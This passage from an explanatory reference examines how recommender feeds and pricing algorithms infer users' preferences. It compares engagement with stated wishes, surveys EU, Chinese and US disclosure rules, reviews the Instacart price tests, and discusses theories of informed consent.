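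The model treats the thoughtful self's preferences as the person's real ones. Bernheim and Rangel would not assume this. They note that when someone's plans conflict with what she does in the moment, some people trust the plan because it avoids temptation, while others trust the choice made in the moment because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. Kleinberg and colleagues don't treat every impulse as harmful, because content that appeals to the impulsive self may also be more enjoyable for the thoughtful one. In that case, a little more moreishness can leave the user better off.

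Raghavan's (2022) summary of the model suggests other evidence that platforms could use, including surveys and how often people come back. In the model, the thoughtful self decides whether to open the app, so return visits are better evidence of value than long visits. Platforms could also turn off autoplay. If people then watch much less of one kind of content, that content may be particularly moreish. Goldin and Reck's method would also work with autoplay, since a platform can switch it on and off at random without changing the clips. The woman on the train may have finished three restoration clips partly because each started by itself, and this test would help check that.

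### Asking users about their own feeds

The largest direct comparison of engagement with stated wishes comes from Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023, for each of 806 American users of Twitter (now X), they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown the user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then saw these tweets in random order and said for each one whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

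Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement-based feed. But participants rated its tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent tweets, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Its tweets were also angrier and more hostile to political opponents. A program that treated time on the site as evidence of what users want would have been almost right about tweets in general but wrong about political tweets.

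In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues examined the basic human values expressed in the feeds of 715 American users of X. They traced the mismatch between feeds and users' stated values to tensions in engagement itself. If they are right, predicting engagement more accurately won't remove the mismatch.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied 20 Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants first had a minute to scroll through eight news posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones, but hadn't engaged with them any more while scrolling.

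In an interview, each participant chose an imaginary user, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist, and built an ideal feed for that person from 15 posts. These feeds resembled an engagement-ranked feed less than random feeds did. Participants mostly wanted balance and accuracy, and gave less weight to relevance and entertainment.

The study is better evidence of how people reason about a feed than of how often their wishes and behaviour conflict. Kim and colleagues excluded four people who showed no such conflict. They also told participants to react instinctively to the first set of posts, which may have increased the conflict. The engagement-based feed in the interviews ranked posts by the attention they had attracted on Facebook, so it reflected the public's behaviour rather than the participants'.

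### Feeds without personalisation

Milli and colleagues could isolate the effect of the ranking because they had the most recent tweets for comparison. But the algorithm had influenced those tweets too. People tend to follow accounts that have appeared in their feeds, and users may learn to write what the algorithm promotes. The comparison may therefore understate how much the algorithm has changed what people see.

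Random selection avoids the dependence on whom people follow. If an app sometimes picks clips at random from its whole catalogue, each clip's chance of appearing is known, as propensity weighting requires, and is never zero. But this produces little data about any one person. If a user makes 100 choices a day and one in a hundred is between two random clips, she makes only 100 such choices in 100 days. Even if all of them were between restoration and football, the estimate of how often she picks restoration could easily be off by 10 percentage points, and her tastes might have changed in the meantime. Pooling data from thousands of users would give precise averages within a day, but those averages would be little help in estimating her own preferences.

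Random selection also leaves other influences in place. Captions and autoplay can still influence what she watches, and she still has whatever tastes the personalised feed has given her. If she doesn't know that a clip is random, she may trust it as a recommendation. A long run of random clips might be so dull that she closes the app, and then most of the data would come from unusually patient users.

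To find out whether an influence outlasts the feed, a platform could switch personalisation off for weeks and see whether people's choices change back. Milli and colleagues cite some evidence on political feelings, from experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on political hostility between two weeks and three months after the experiments began. But changing the feed for some users doesn't change what everyone else posts, so these experiments couldn't measure any effect ranking has through what people post.

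### Stated wishes are biased too

Asking people what they want has its own problems. They may say they want serious news because it sounds better than gossip, or they may not know enough to say what would satisfy them. Two of Kim's participants wanted to build educational and trustworthy feeds but didn't know which news outlets were reliable, and they ended up favouring posts that attracted attention. A feed that has changed people's tastes may also have changed their answers to survey questions about those tastes.

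Reflection doesn't remove every bias either. Milli and colleagues took the 20 or so tweets each participant had rated and built a new feed from the ten the participant most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based feed, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It had fewer attacks on the participant's own side and about as many on the other side. They contrast this with research on Facebook, where ranking by engagement showed people more content from their own racial or religious group, and ranking by stated wishes showed them less. People may therefore favour their own political side deliberately, not just by reflex.

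Kim's participants, by contrast, built feeds that mixed left and right about as much as the engagement-based feed did. One likely reason is that they were choosing for somebody else. Kim and colleagues used imaginary users so that participants wouldn't feel they had to make themselves look good. This is a reasonable precaution, but people may think that others should see both sides without wanting to do so themselves. The task probably comes closer to measuring their values than their preferences.

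Milli and colleagues also tried a remedy for the political bias. When a participant wanted several tweets equally, the researchers picked the less hostile ones instead of picking at random. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side. But the participants hadn't chosen the goal of reducing hostility, so the remedy improves the feed by the researchers' standards without making the survey answers more accurate.

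A better reply to the objection is that clicks and answers tend to go wrong for different reasons. A wish to look serious can distort what a user says about gossip, but it has less effect on what she watches alone. Autoplay can keep her watching, but it doesn't directly affect her survey answers. When her clicks and answers agree, they are better evidence together than either is alone. When they disagree, the platform at least knows not to assume that her clicks simply reflect what she wants. Agreement isn't proof, since a month of restoration clips could have affected both.

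Bernheim doubts that people always have an already formed preference for either method to find. He thinks they often weigh the different parts of their experience only when they have to choose or answer a question, and the result can depend on what is on their minds at the time. He still bases welfare on choices, but only those people make with a correct understanding of their options. Surveys can help predict such choices where nobody has observed them. If the woman on the train said she wanted fewer restoration clips, the three she watched would still count, but the app would have a reason to explain how it had picked them, offer her something else as well, and see what she chose.

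## What the law requires people to be told

The law may already require the app to explain some of this to the woman on the train. If she lived in France, the app would have to describe in its terms and conditions how it chooses clips. In China, it would have to tell her prominently that an algorithm recommends them, and in California, it would have to reveal what it had inferred about her tastes if she asked. None of these laws requires the app to tell her that the feed may be changing those tastes.

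### Feeds in the EU and China

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms, apart from small companies, to set out the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. In the Council of the EU's text of the Act, these must include at least the most significant criteria for what a user sees and the reasons for their relative importance. A platform might write that it ranks clips mainly by watch time, because watching is a good sign of interest. A user who read this would learn that an algorithm selects the clips and that it learns from her viewing. She might not learn that the goal is to keep her on the app, since Article 27 doesn't expressly require platforms to state it. She would also learn nothing about what the app had inferred about her.

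The same Act requires more disclosure for advertisements. Under Article 26, users must be able to tell in real time that something is an advertisement and who paid for it, and the advertisement must lead directly to an explanation of why they are seeing it. The woman on the train could tap an advertisement for floor varnish to find out why it had appeared, but she might have to search a legal document to find out why she had been shown three restoration clips before it.

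Article 38 gives people a choice as well as information. It requires the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling (text reproduced in Prighter's *Article 38 Recommender systems*). A feed that lists the newest posts first would qualify. Amazon tried to avoid this duty in *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025), but the EU's General Court dismissed the case.

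The unprofiled feed doesn't have to be the default, but Article 27 requires platforms to let users switch at any time, directly from the feed. In *We filed a complaint against Meta* (2025), Bits of Freedom objects that people can't set an unprofiled feed as their default on Facebook or Instagram. DSA Observatory's *Investigation* reports limited access to such feeds on Facebook, TikTok and Snapchat. In May 2026 the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, opened two formal investigations into Meta over concerns that manipulative design may prevent people from choosing an unprofiled feed (*Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram*, 2026).

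Those investigations also rely on Article 25, which bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. One example in the Act is repeatedly asking for a choice the user has already made. But Article 25 doesn't apply to practices already covered by EU data protection law or the directive on unfair commercial practices. Since most recommenders run on personal data and many are used to sell things, this exception could exclude much of what the article seems to cover.

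The Act's rules on risk have come closest to challenging the way feeds infer preferences. Articles 34 and 35 require the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems create, including risks to mental health. In early November 2026 the European Commission, which enforces these rules, preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risks of the "rabbit hole effect" of its For You feed. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that the finding concerns sequences of similar videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. According to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), the Commission said that when someone keeps watching videos about weight loss, the system treats this as "positive signs of interest" and recommends more. TikTok disputes the findings and could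 face a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

The Commission is objecting to inferring what people want from what they watch, since people can watch a video about weight loss out of distress as easily as enjoyment. But it found that TikTok failed to assess the risk and failed to reduce it. The company could comply with both articles by changing the feed, without telling users anything.

China requires companies to disclose more in a single notice. Under its provisions on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, companies must tell users conspicuously that they use such algorithms and publish the basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms. They must also let users switch off personalised recommendations and choose or delete the tags that describe their characteristics. A tag such as "old houses" is an inferred preference, so a user who opens the list can see and correct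 part of what the system has inferred about her. Companies can more easily evade the duty to state a purpose, because they can write that the purpose is to improve the user's experience.

### What a company infers about a person

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers value inference almost by definition, because it defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as personal preferences and interests. When a company collects data from someone, Article 13 requires it to tell them what it will use the data for and which legal ground it relies on. One such ground is consent, which must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Another is the company's own "legitimate interests", which does not require people's agreement, but they may object under Article 21. The company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons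 to continue. If the profiling is for direct marketing, it must stop regardless.

The notice describes purposes in general terms. A person has to request her data under Article 15 to find out what a company has inferred about her. European data protection authorities count inferred preferences as part of that data.

Three rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have extended these rules in ways that matter for inferences.

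The first case, C-184/20 in 2022, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required certain people to declare their private interests, including the name of a spouse or partner. An official body published the declarations online. The GDPR gives extra protection to data revealing such things as health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. The Court held that this protection covers a partner's name, even though it isn't on the list, because readers can often work out someone's sexual orientation from it.

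A viewing history can allow similar deductions. If someone watches clips about fasting every Ramadan, a program can reasonably infer her religion, and the company may then need her explicit consent or one of a few other exceptions. In case C-252/21, decided in 2023, the Court added that this protection applies whether or not the deduction is correct and whether or not the company was trying to make it. The protected categories also include political opinions and philosophical beliefs, but many values fall outside them. An advertiser who decides that the woman on the train cares about craftsmanship has probably inferred nothing that the law treats as sensitive.

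The 2023 case concerned Meta's practice of combining data about what people did on Facebook with data about what they did on other websites and apps. Meta argued that it needed the data to provide the personalised service in its contract with users. The Court doubted that the contract required personalised content, since Meta could offer an equivalent service without it, but left the German court to decide. It also held that users of a free social network cannot reasonably expect the company to use their data for personalised advertising without their consent. If Meta asks for consent, users must be free to refuse individual uses that the contract doesn't require and still use the service, if necessary for an appropriate fee. A company therefore can't treat users' ignorance of its methods as permission, because what they reasonably expect limits what it may do without asking.

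A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated check rated her creditworthiness too low. The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. In 2025, the Court held in her case (C-203/22) that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The company has to explain, in a form she can understand, how it used her data to reach the result. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or data protection authority has to see the information and weigh her right to it against the company's interest in secrecy.

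Such an explanation would suit a feed well. The app could show the woman that it would have offered two football clips next if she had left the first restoration clip after three seconds. But this right applies to automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and choosing the next clip is unlikely to count as one.

California takes a more direct approach. Under its Consumer Privacy Act, personal information includes any inference that a business uses to build a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, attitudes or behaviour. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general concluded that a business must disclose these inferences to a consumer who asks, including those it generated itself, but need not reveal trade secrets such as the algorithm behind them. A Californian can therefore find out what the app concluded about her, but may not learn how it reached those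 conclusions. The terms and conditions available to a European describe only the method, and only roughly. The woman on the train would need to know both the conclusions and the method to notice if the app had mistaken her watching three convenient clips for a passion.

### Chatbots and manipulation

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies that provide chatbots and other systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. It also requires generated content to carry a machine-readable mark. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule, and fines under Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

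The European Commission has also written guidelines on what counts as telling people. In July, its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) stated that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in every EU language. By November, its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) described them as adopted and offered the translations.

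Under the European Commission's guidelines (2026), a chatbot notice is insufficient if it appears only in the terms and conditions or is a vague statement such as "Services on this website use AI". One prominent notice before the first interaction will usually be enough, but riskier systems such as AI companions are likely to need reminders. The Commission also warns companies not to assume that people will find it obvious they are dealing with an AI just because they know AIs exist. The same difference between knowing about algorithms and recognising one while using it arises in surveys of awareness.

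The guidelines require no disclosure for feeds, because they list recommender systems among the systems that don't interact directly with people, together with search tools that don't generate content. The same list exempts text autocompletion, the kind of tool that changed people's opinions about social media and the death penalty in the writing experiments. The DSA puts the explanation of a feed in the terms and conditions, which the Commission rejects as the only place to disclose a chatbot. Fabbri, in a thesis on EU rules for recommenders, asks whether their absence from the AI Act was a missed opportunity.

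Even where Article 50 applies, companies only have to tell users that they are dealing with an AI. They can comply without disclosing that a chatbot remembers what users tell it, infers things about them or adapts its answers. A separate rule requires companies to tell people when a system is reading their emotions, but the Commission says they don't have to state the purpose.

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban covers a system only if it seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads her to a decision she would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The distortion need not be the aim, so the ban could apply to a company that never intended to manipulate anyone. But the requirement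 of significant harm excludes most of what this reference has described. For example, a month of restoration clips can change someone's tastes without harming her by any ordinary standard.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which delayed the rules for high-risk systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the regulation withdrew nothing that was already in force, so the ban on manipulation still stands. Its additions to Article 5 concern AI-made intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

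### Personalised prices

New York requires the shortest and most visible notice. Under its Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, a business whose algorithm uses a consumer's personal data to set a price must show this sentence with the price: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The law took effect on 10 November 2025 (Epstein Becker Green, *When Your Data Sets Your Price*). Goodwin's *New York Enacts Legislation Requiring the Disclosure of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) gives the example of a hotel that charges more to someone booking from a wealthy postcode.

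The attorney general can seek penalties of $1,000 per violation without proving that any consumer was harmed, but consumers can't sue, according to BCLP's *New York’s Sweeping Algorithmic Pricing Reforms*. Proskauer's *Your Data, Your Price* (2026) lists the exceptions, which include insurers, many financial institutions, and taxi and ride-hailing fares that use location only to calculate distance and time. Gadget Review's *NYC Just Forced Companies to Admit They’re Spying on You* reports that a federal judge rejected retailers' challenge to the law and called the required statement factually accurate.

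The rules compare as follows:

| Rule | What people learn | Who learns it, and when | Unawareness it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 27 | The main criteria behind a feed | Any user who opens the terms and conditions | Selection and learning |
| DSA, Article 38 | That a feed without profiling exists | Users of the largest platforms, at the feed | Learning, by offering a way to avoid it |
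| GDPR, Article 13 | What a company uses their data for | Everyone, when the company collects it | Learning and purpose |
| GDPR, Article 15 | The data held on them, and the logic of significant automated decisions | People who ask | Learning and purpose |
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | That they are dealing with an AI | Chatbot users, by the first interaction | Selection, in part |
| China's 2022 provisions | That an algorithm recommends items, and why | All users, conspicuously | Selection and purpose |
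| California's privacy act | The inferences in their profile | Residents who ask | Learning and purpose |
| New York's pricing act | That an algorithm used their data to set the price | Shoppers, next to the price | Selection and learning |

No rule in the table requires anyone to tell people that a system is influencing them. The two articles that address influence, Article 25 of the DSA and Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, forbid its worst forms but do not require disclosure of the rest.

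### The Instacart price tests

In December 2025 an investigation by Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups, Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union, showed that the American grocery delivery company Instacart had been charging people different prices for the same product, in the same store, at the same time. The investigators had asked volunteers to fill identical baskets and compare them. *Instacart may be jacking up your grocery prices using AI, study shows* (Lozo, 2025) describes about 200 volunteers checking 20 items in September, while *New Report Exposes Instacart’s Hidden Price Games* (Groundwork Collaborative, 2025) refers to more than 400 shoppers in four cities, which may include further rounds of testing.

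According to Quartz, the same dozen eggs had five prices between $3.99 and $4.79 at a Safeway in Washington. 6abc's *Instacart responds to new report on grocery store price experiments* (2025) reports that some people in Seattle saw a box of crackers at $3.99 and others at $4.89, a gap of 23%. The price of a whole basket varied by about 7%, which the investigators estimated could cost a household as much as $1,200 a year. To pay that much extra, a family would have to spend about $17,000 a year on groceries and always get the higher prices. Few families would always get them if prices were random, as Instacart maintained.

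Instacart told the investigators that the tests helped to "better understand consumer preferences", according to Foodbeast's *Instacart Confirms A.I. Pricing Tests That Charge Shoppers Different Amounts*. The tests were experiments to infer what shoppers value, and random prices work well for that. Suppose a store shows eggs at $3.99 to 1,000 shoppers and at $4.79 to another 1,000, and 600 of the first group buy them but only 540 of the second. Because it assigned the prices at random, the store can conclude that about 6% of shoppers would pay $3.99 but not $4.79. The higher price also brings in more money, $2,587 instead of $2,394.

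The shoppers' ignorance probably made their purchases better evidence of what the eggs were worth to them. Someone who values the eggs at $5 might refuse to pay $4.79 if she knew that her neighbour was paying $3.99, either in protest or to teach the store to charge her less. Better evidence of what the eggs are worth to her is also more useful to anyone who wants to raise her prices.

New York's label would not have warned the shopper, mainly because a random price doesn't use her personal data and so needs no label even now. The law also took effect two months after the volunteers found the price differences in September. It would require a label if a store later used her past purchases to set her price. The law covers how a seller uses what it knows about a shopper's willingness to pay, but not the experiment that produced that knowledge.

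The other rules would have done little more for her, even if they had all applied to her. In California she could have asked for any inferences the company had recorded about her, but she would have done so only if something had prompted her to ask. In the EU, Instacart would have had to state why it was collecting her purchase data, but a line about price research in its privacy notice would probably have been enough. EU consumer law also requires online sellers to tell buyers when automated decision-making has personalised a price, but this too leaves out random prices. China prohibits unreasonable price differences based on people's preferences or habits, but a random price depends on neither. Article 27 of the DSA covers the order of recommendations and Article 50 of the AI Act covers conversations, so neither applies to grocery prices.

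The shoppers found out because volunteers compared their screens. Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025) describes a response that included a letter from members of Congress and an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Instacart ended the tests on 22 December, less than two weeks after the report. The Associated Press's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) says the tests were meant to show retailers what prices customers would pay. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* adds that Instacart stopped offering retailers the technology.

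### Whether people use what they are told

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that laws like these are bound to disappoint, because mandated disclosure works only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies present it well, and people notice it, read it, understand it and use it to decide. Each step often fails, and the people's step fails most. A single notice can contain more than anyone can absorb, and people see dozens a day, so even short ones compete for their attention.

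They argue that simpler notices won't solve the problem, because shortening the description of a complicated subject doesn't make the subject simple. "We recommend clips based on your activity" is short and true, but it tells the woman on the train almost nothing that would help her. They also think that disclosure does harm, because it is easy for lawmakers to require and lets them appear to have dealt with a problem that needed a different remedy.

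An experiment by Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch supports the claim that people rarely read privacy policies and terms of service carefully. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, they asked 543 American university students to sign up for a fictitious social network called NameDrop. 74% skipped the privacy policy by choosing a quick sign-up option. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on the policy, which should have taken about half an hour to read. The terms of service said that NameDrop could share data with the National Security Agency and with employers, and that users would give up their first-born child as payment. About 98% missed these clauses, judging by the concerns they raised afterwards.

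The participants were students joining a site through a study, so they may have assumed that someone at the university had checked it. But few people in any setting would read terms that take half an hour to read, and Article 27 requires the explanation of a feed to appear in the terms.

The objection is weaker against a short message at the point of choice. In the election experiment, marks beside individual search results changed which pages people opened, and New York's sentence appears next to the price. But shoppers could get used to that sentence and stop noticing it. The Commission's guidelines mention the same danger for chatbots, which they call "banner blindness". If most online shops come to use personal data in their prices, most will also carry the label, and shoppers will no longer be able to use it to pick a better shop.

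Article 38 offers people an alternative as well as a notice, so one way to judge it is by how many people choose the alternative. Platforms have published little data on this, and the closest evidence is about other optional settings. *Measuring Risk* (2026), by KGI, a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, draws on internal company documents from US lawsuits. It reports that Meta accurately predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an opt-in feature reminding them to take a break, and that TikTok's managers at first required that new screen-time tools reduce usage by no more than 5%.

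The 99% figure is about teenagers and a reminder to stop, so it can't be applied to all users choosing a feed. If an equally small share of users chose unprofiled feeds, platforms might conclude that people prefer profiling, which would repeat the mistake of inferring a preference from a default. A platform could test whether people prefer profiling by applying Goldin and Reck's method, with the unprofiled feed as the default for a random half of new users.

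### Telling regulators and researchers instead

Disclosure may be worth having even if hardly any users read it, because other people do. *Regulating high-reach AI* discusses "vertical" transparency in the DSA, in which platforms give information to oversight bodies as well as the public. Journalists and consumer groups can also read the terms and conditions and compare the stated criteria with what a feed does. If a company misdescribes its recommender there, it has made a false statement that a regulator can act on.

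The DSA gives these readers more information than it gives users. Under Article 40, regulators can require the largest platforms to explain the design, logic and testing of their recommenders. Vetted independent researchers can obtain data to study risks to society. The platforms also have to pay for an independent audit every year. A regulator could find out things the woman on the train is unlikely to learn from any notice, such as whether the app counts clips it never showed her as clips she rejected, and whether it has ever tested how far the feed changes people's tastes.

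Getting the data has been harder than the text of the Act suggests. Slaughter and May's *TikTok and Meta found to have breached DSA* describes the Commission's preliminary findings that both companies had obstructed researchers, leaving them with partial or unreliable data. The 99% and 5% figures that KGI reports came out through American litigation, and volunteers found the Instacart prices by shopping. The enforcement record so far is better evidence that outsiders can use such information than that the law reliably gets it to them.

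Oversight has had some effect on design, unlike notices to users. Besides the case against TikTok's For You feed, the European Commission preliminarily found in July 2026 that Meta had not adequately assessed the risks of infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). If the Commission confirms these findings, the companies will have to change features that keep people watching whether or not they want to, and viewing time will become somewhat better evidence of what people like.

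But informing a regulator doesn't inform the user. Even after the most thorough audit, the woman on the train may still believe that everyone sees the same clips and choose what to watch on that basis. An auditor can require the app to draw more careful conclusions from her clicks, but she still won't have agreed to let it draw conclusions from them at all.

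## What valid consent to value inference would require

The woman on the train tapped "I agree" when she installed the app. That may satisfy the law in some places, but it doesn't settle whether she really agreed to let a company infer her values. Most of the useful theory on consent comes from medicine, where doctors and researchers have long had to ask for permission.

*The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) reports wide agreement that informed consent has five elements. The person is told what is proposed, understands it, is competent to decide, decides voluntarily, and consents. Faden and Beauchamp take consent to mean that she authorises the other party to go ahead.

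They don't think this list works as a definition, though, because disclosure isn't strictly necessary. A doctor who needs an operation may understand it perfectly without being told anything. In their own definition, a person gives informed consent when she intentionally authorises something, with substantial understanding and without substantial control by others. A patient who simply obeys a doctor's orders may not have authorised anything. Someone who authorises a treatment knows that she is giving the doctor a right to act and taking on some of the responsibility for the result.

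"Informed consent" can also mean consent that satisfies an institution's rules. Faden and Beauchamp give the example of Carol, aged 19, who decides after careful thought to give a kidney to her twin sister in a state where the age of consent for surgery is 21. She has authorised the operation, but her consent doesn't count under the rules. When the woman on the train tapped, she may have given consent that does count under the rules, but she only wanted to watch some clips and didn't know she was permitting anyone to estimate what she cares about.

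Competence matters most for children, who use many of the same apps. Faden and Beauchamp treat competence mainly as a way to decide whom it is appropriate to ask for consent. Age is a crude measure of competence, as Carol's case shows, but an app with little other information about a new user may have no better one.

### Four things a person might agree to

Companies often ask people to accept "personalisation", which can combine four different permissions:

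| Permission | What it lets the app do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Keep a record of her behaviour | Store which clips she finished |
| Inference | Estimate her preferences or values from a record | Conclude that she cares about craftsmanship |
| Use | Act on the estimate | Order her feed, choose advertisements or set prices |
| Influence | Change what she chooses or wants | Give her a taste for old houses |

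A video app can record what a user watches, infer her interests, use those inferences, and influence what she watches next. Agreeing to one of these doesn't imply agreeing to the next. She might want a record so that she can finish a clip on another phone, but not want anyone to draw conclusions from it. She might welcome an estimate of her interests for ordering her feed, but object if an advertiser used it to sell her a loan. The app can also influence her without doing the other three, since autoplay can keep her watching when the app has no data about her.

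People sometimes agree to have their wants changed. Someone may join a running club hoping to start enjoying exercise, or ask a friend to talk her out of smoking. But she knows which way the club or the friend will push her. If a feed maximises watch time, even the company may not know whether a user will end up wanting an old house or a motorbike. The user can agree to take that chance, but only if someone tells her about it.

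### Inferences that nobody can list in advance

Telling a user what an app will infer is harder than telling her what it will record. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, describe a "transparency paradox". A notice simple enough to follow leaves out the details that determine how the data will affect people, and including those details would confuse even sophisticated users.

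They also argue that full notice in advance is impossible, because companies often collect data before they know what it can be used for. Suppose the app records in March that the woman watches with the sound off. In October, an analyst finds that people who do this early in the morning often have a baby at home. Even an honest company could not have included that inference in its March notice.

Better wording doesn't seem to solve the first problem either. *Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024) cites experiments in which simplifying privacy notices had essentially no effect on how well people understood them. Many readers also start with false beliefs. In a 2014 Pew survey that Solove cites, 52% of people thought a privacy policy meant that a company kept all its information about users confidential. Solove has studied privacy for more than 25 years and says he still can't confidently decide whether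 to use a smart doorbell.

People may be able to consent to value inference without being told about each inference in advance. Faden and Beauchamp allow that a patient could autonomously authorise a doctor to make every decision about her treatment without hearing about them beforehand. This is reasonable because she knows what the doctor is trying to achieve. A person who lets an app infer "anything that helps us improve our services" has no such assurance, because changes that benefit the company may harm her.

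A company can avoid the problem by limiting its inferences instead of trying to predict them. It could promise to estimate interest in a fixed list of topics and to ask again before estimating anything else. The analyst would then have to leave the finding about babies unused or get permission for it. This limit would hurt the company, since unplanned discoveries are much of what makes large collections of data valuable.

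### Too many requests

Even good requests for consent become useless if people get too many of them. Solove cites a 2008 estimate that reading privacy notices would take a person about 201 hours a year. Notices averaged 2,514 words then, and by 2018 those of the 20 most-used apps averaged 3,964.

Separating the four permissions makes this worse. Suppose someone has 50 apps, and each asks one question about recording, one about inference, one about influence and five about different uses. Answering all 400 questions at a minute each would take her nearly seven hours, and she would have to start again whenever the apps changed. Most people would click whatever dismissed the questions. Solove calls this consent fatigue and observes that consent becomes less reliable the more the law depends on it.

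He doesn't want to abolish consent, because the government would then have to decide nearly every use of personal data, including uses that many people want. Instead, he proposes that the law recognise most consent to data collection as "murky", meaning somewhere between a real agreement and none. Murky consent would give a company only a weak permission, subject to four duties:

1. It must obtain consent honestly, using stricter methods when the risk is higher.
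2. It must not use data in ways that people wouldn't reasonably expect.
3. It must put people's interests ahead of its own.
4. It must not expose them or society to unreasonable risk.

Under the second duty, a company couldn't start training AI on its users' data just by adding a line to its privacy notice. Some scholars still want the stronger kind of consent. *Privacy Law's Consent Conundrum* (Elvy, 2024), an invited response to Solove, devotes one of its two main parts to making consent more meaningful.

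Murky consent suits the recording of clicks, where asking each time would be absurd. The third duty is harder to apply to value inference, because a company that has to put a user's interests first needs to know what they are. If it infers them from her watch time, it will conclude that a feed that keeps her watching is good for her, and the duty will require nothing new. For the duty to protect her, the company needs some other evidence of what she wants, such as her own answers.

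### When other people agree

People who give consent can expose people who refuse it. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority" and illustrate it with the American retailer Target. The company knew that some customers were pregnant because they had joined its baby shower registry. Analysts found what was distinctive about these women's shopping and used that pattern to find other pregnant customers who hadn't told Target.

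The same method works for values. Suppose a million people use the video app and 20,000 agree to fill in a questionnaire. Among those who watch a lot of restoration clips, 60% say that tradition matters to them, compared with 30% of the rest. The app can then estimate a 60% chance that tradition matters to the woman on the train, although she declined the questionnaire. The more closely the 20,000 resemble the other users, the less her refusal limits what the company can infer about her.

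*Predictive privacy* (Mühlhoff, 2023) treats it as a distinct privacy violation to predict personal information about someone without her knowledge or against her will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment. The prediction doesn't have to be right. Mühlhoff objects to the step from a fact about a group to a prediction about one member, which he calls the "prediction gap". He points out that the GDPR doesn't restrict the processing of anonymised data or the predictive models built from it, and he argues that groups and communities should be able to exercise data rights collectively.

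Individual consent to data collection can't stop a company from building a model with other people's data and using it to infer the preferences of someone who refused. Requiring consent to apply the model would help. Suppose 20,000 volunteers share the data needed to build a model for a video app, and a woman who uses the app refuses. The app still has to feed her own viewing data into the model to estimate her preferences. If the company needed her permission for that step, her refusal would count again, whatever the volunteers had agreed to.

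Refusing can also reveal something about a user. Suppose 10% of users have an illness, and 60% of them refuse to let the app make inferences about them, compared with 20% of everyone else. Of every 100 users, 6 refuse and have the illness, while 18 refuse and don't. Someone who refuses therefore has a 25% chance of being ill, up from 10%. To protect people who refuse, the company would have to promise not to treat refusal as evidence.

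### When the feed has shaped the answer

Suppose the app asks the woman in April whether it may keep personalising her feed. She says yes because she now loves restoration clips. Her answer is sincere, and she may fully understand the question, but the company would be relying on permission that its own feed had helped produce.

The philosopher John Christman has developed a test for such cases. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the original version, in which a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if three conditions hold:

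1. She didn't resist the desire as it developed, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention to the process.
2. Her lack of resistance wasn't due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Her reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

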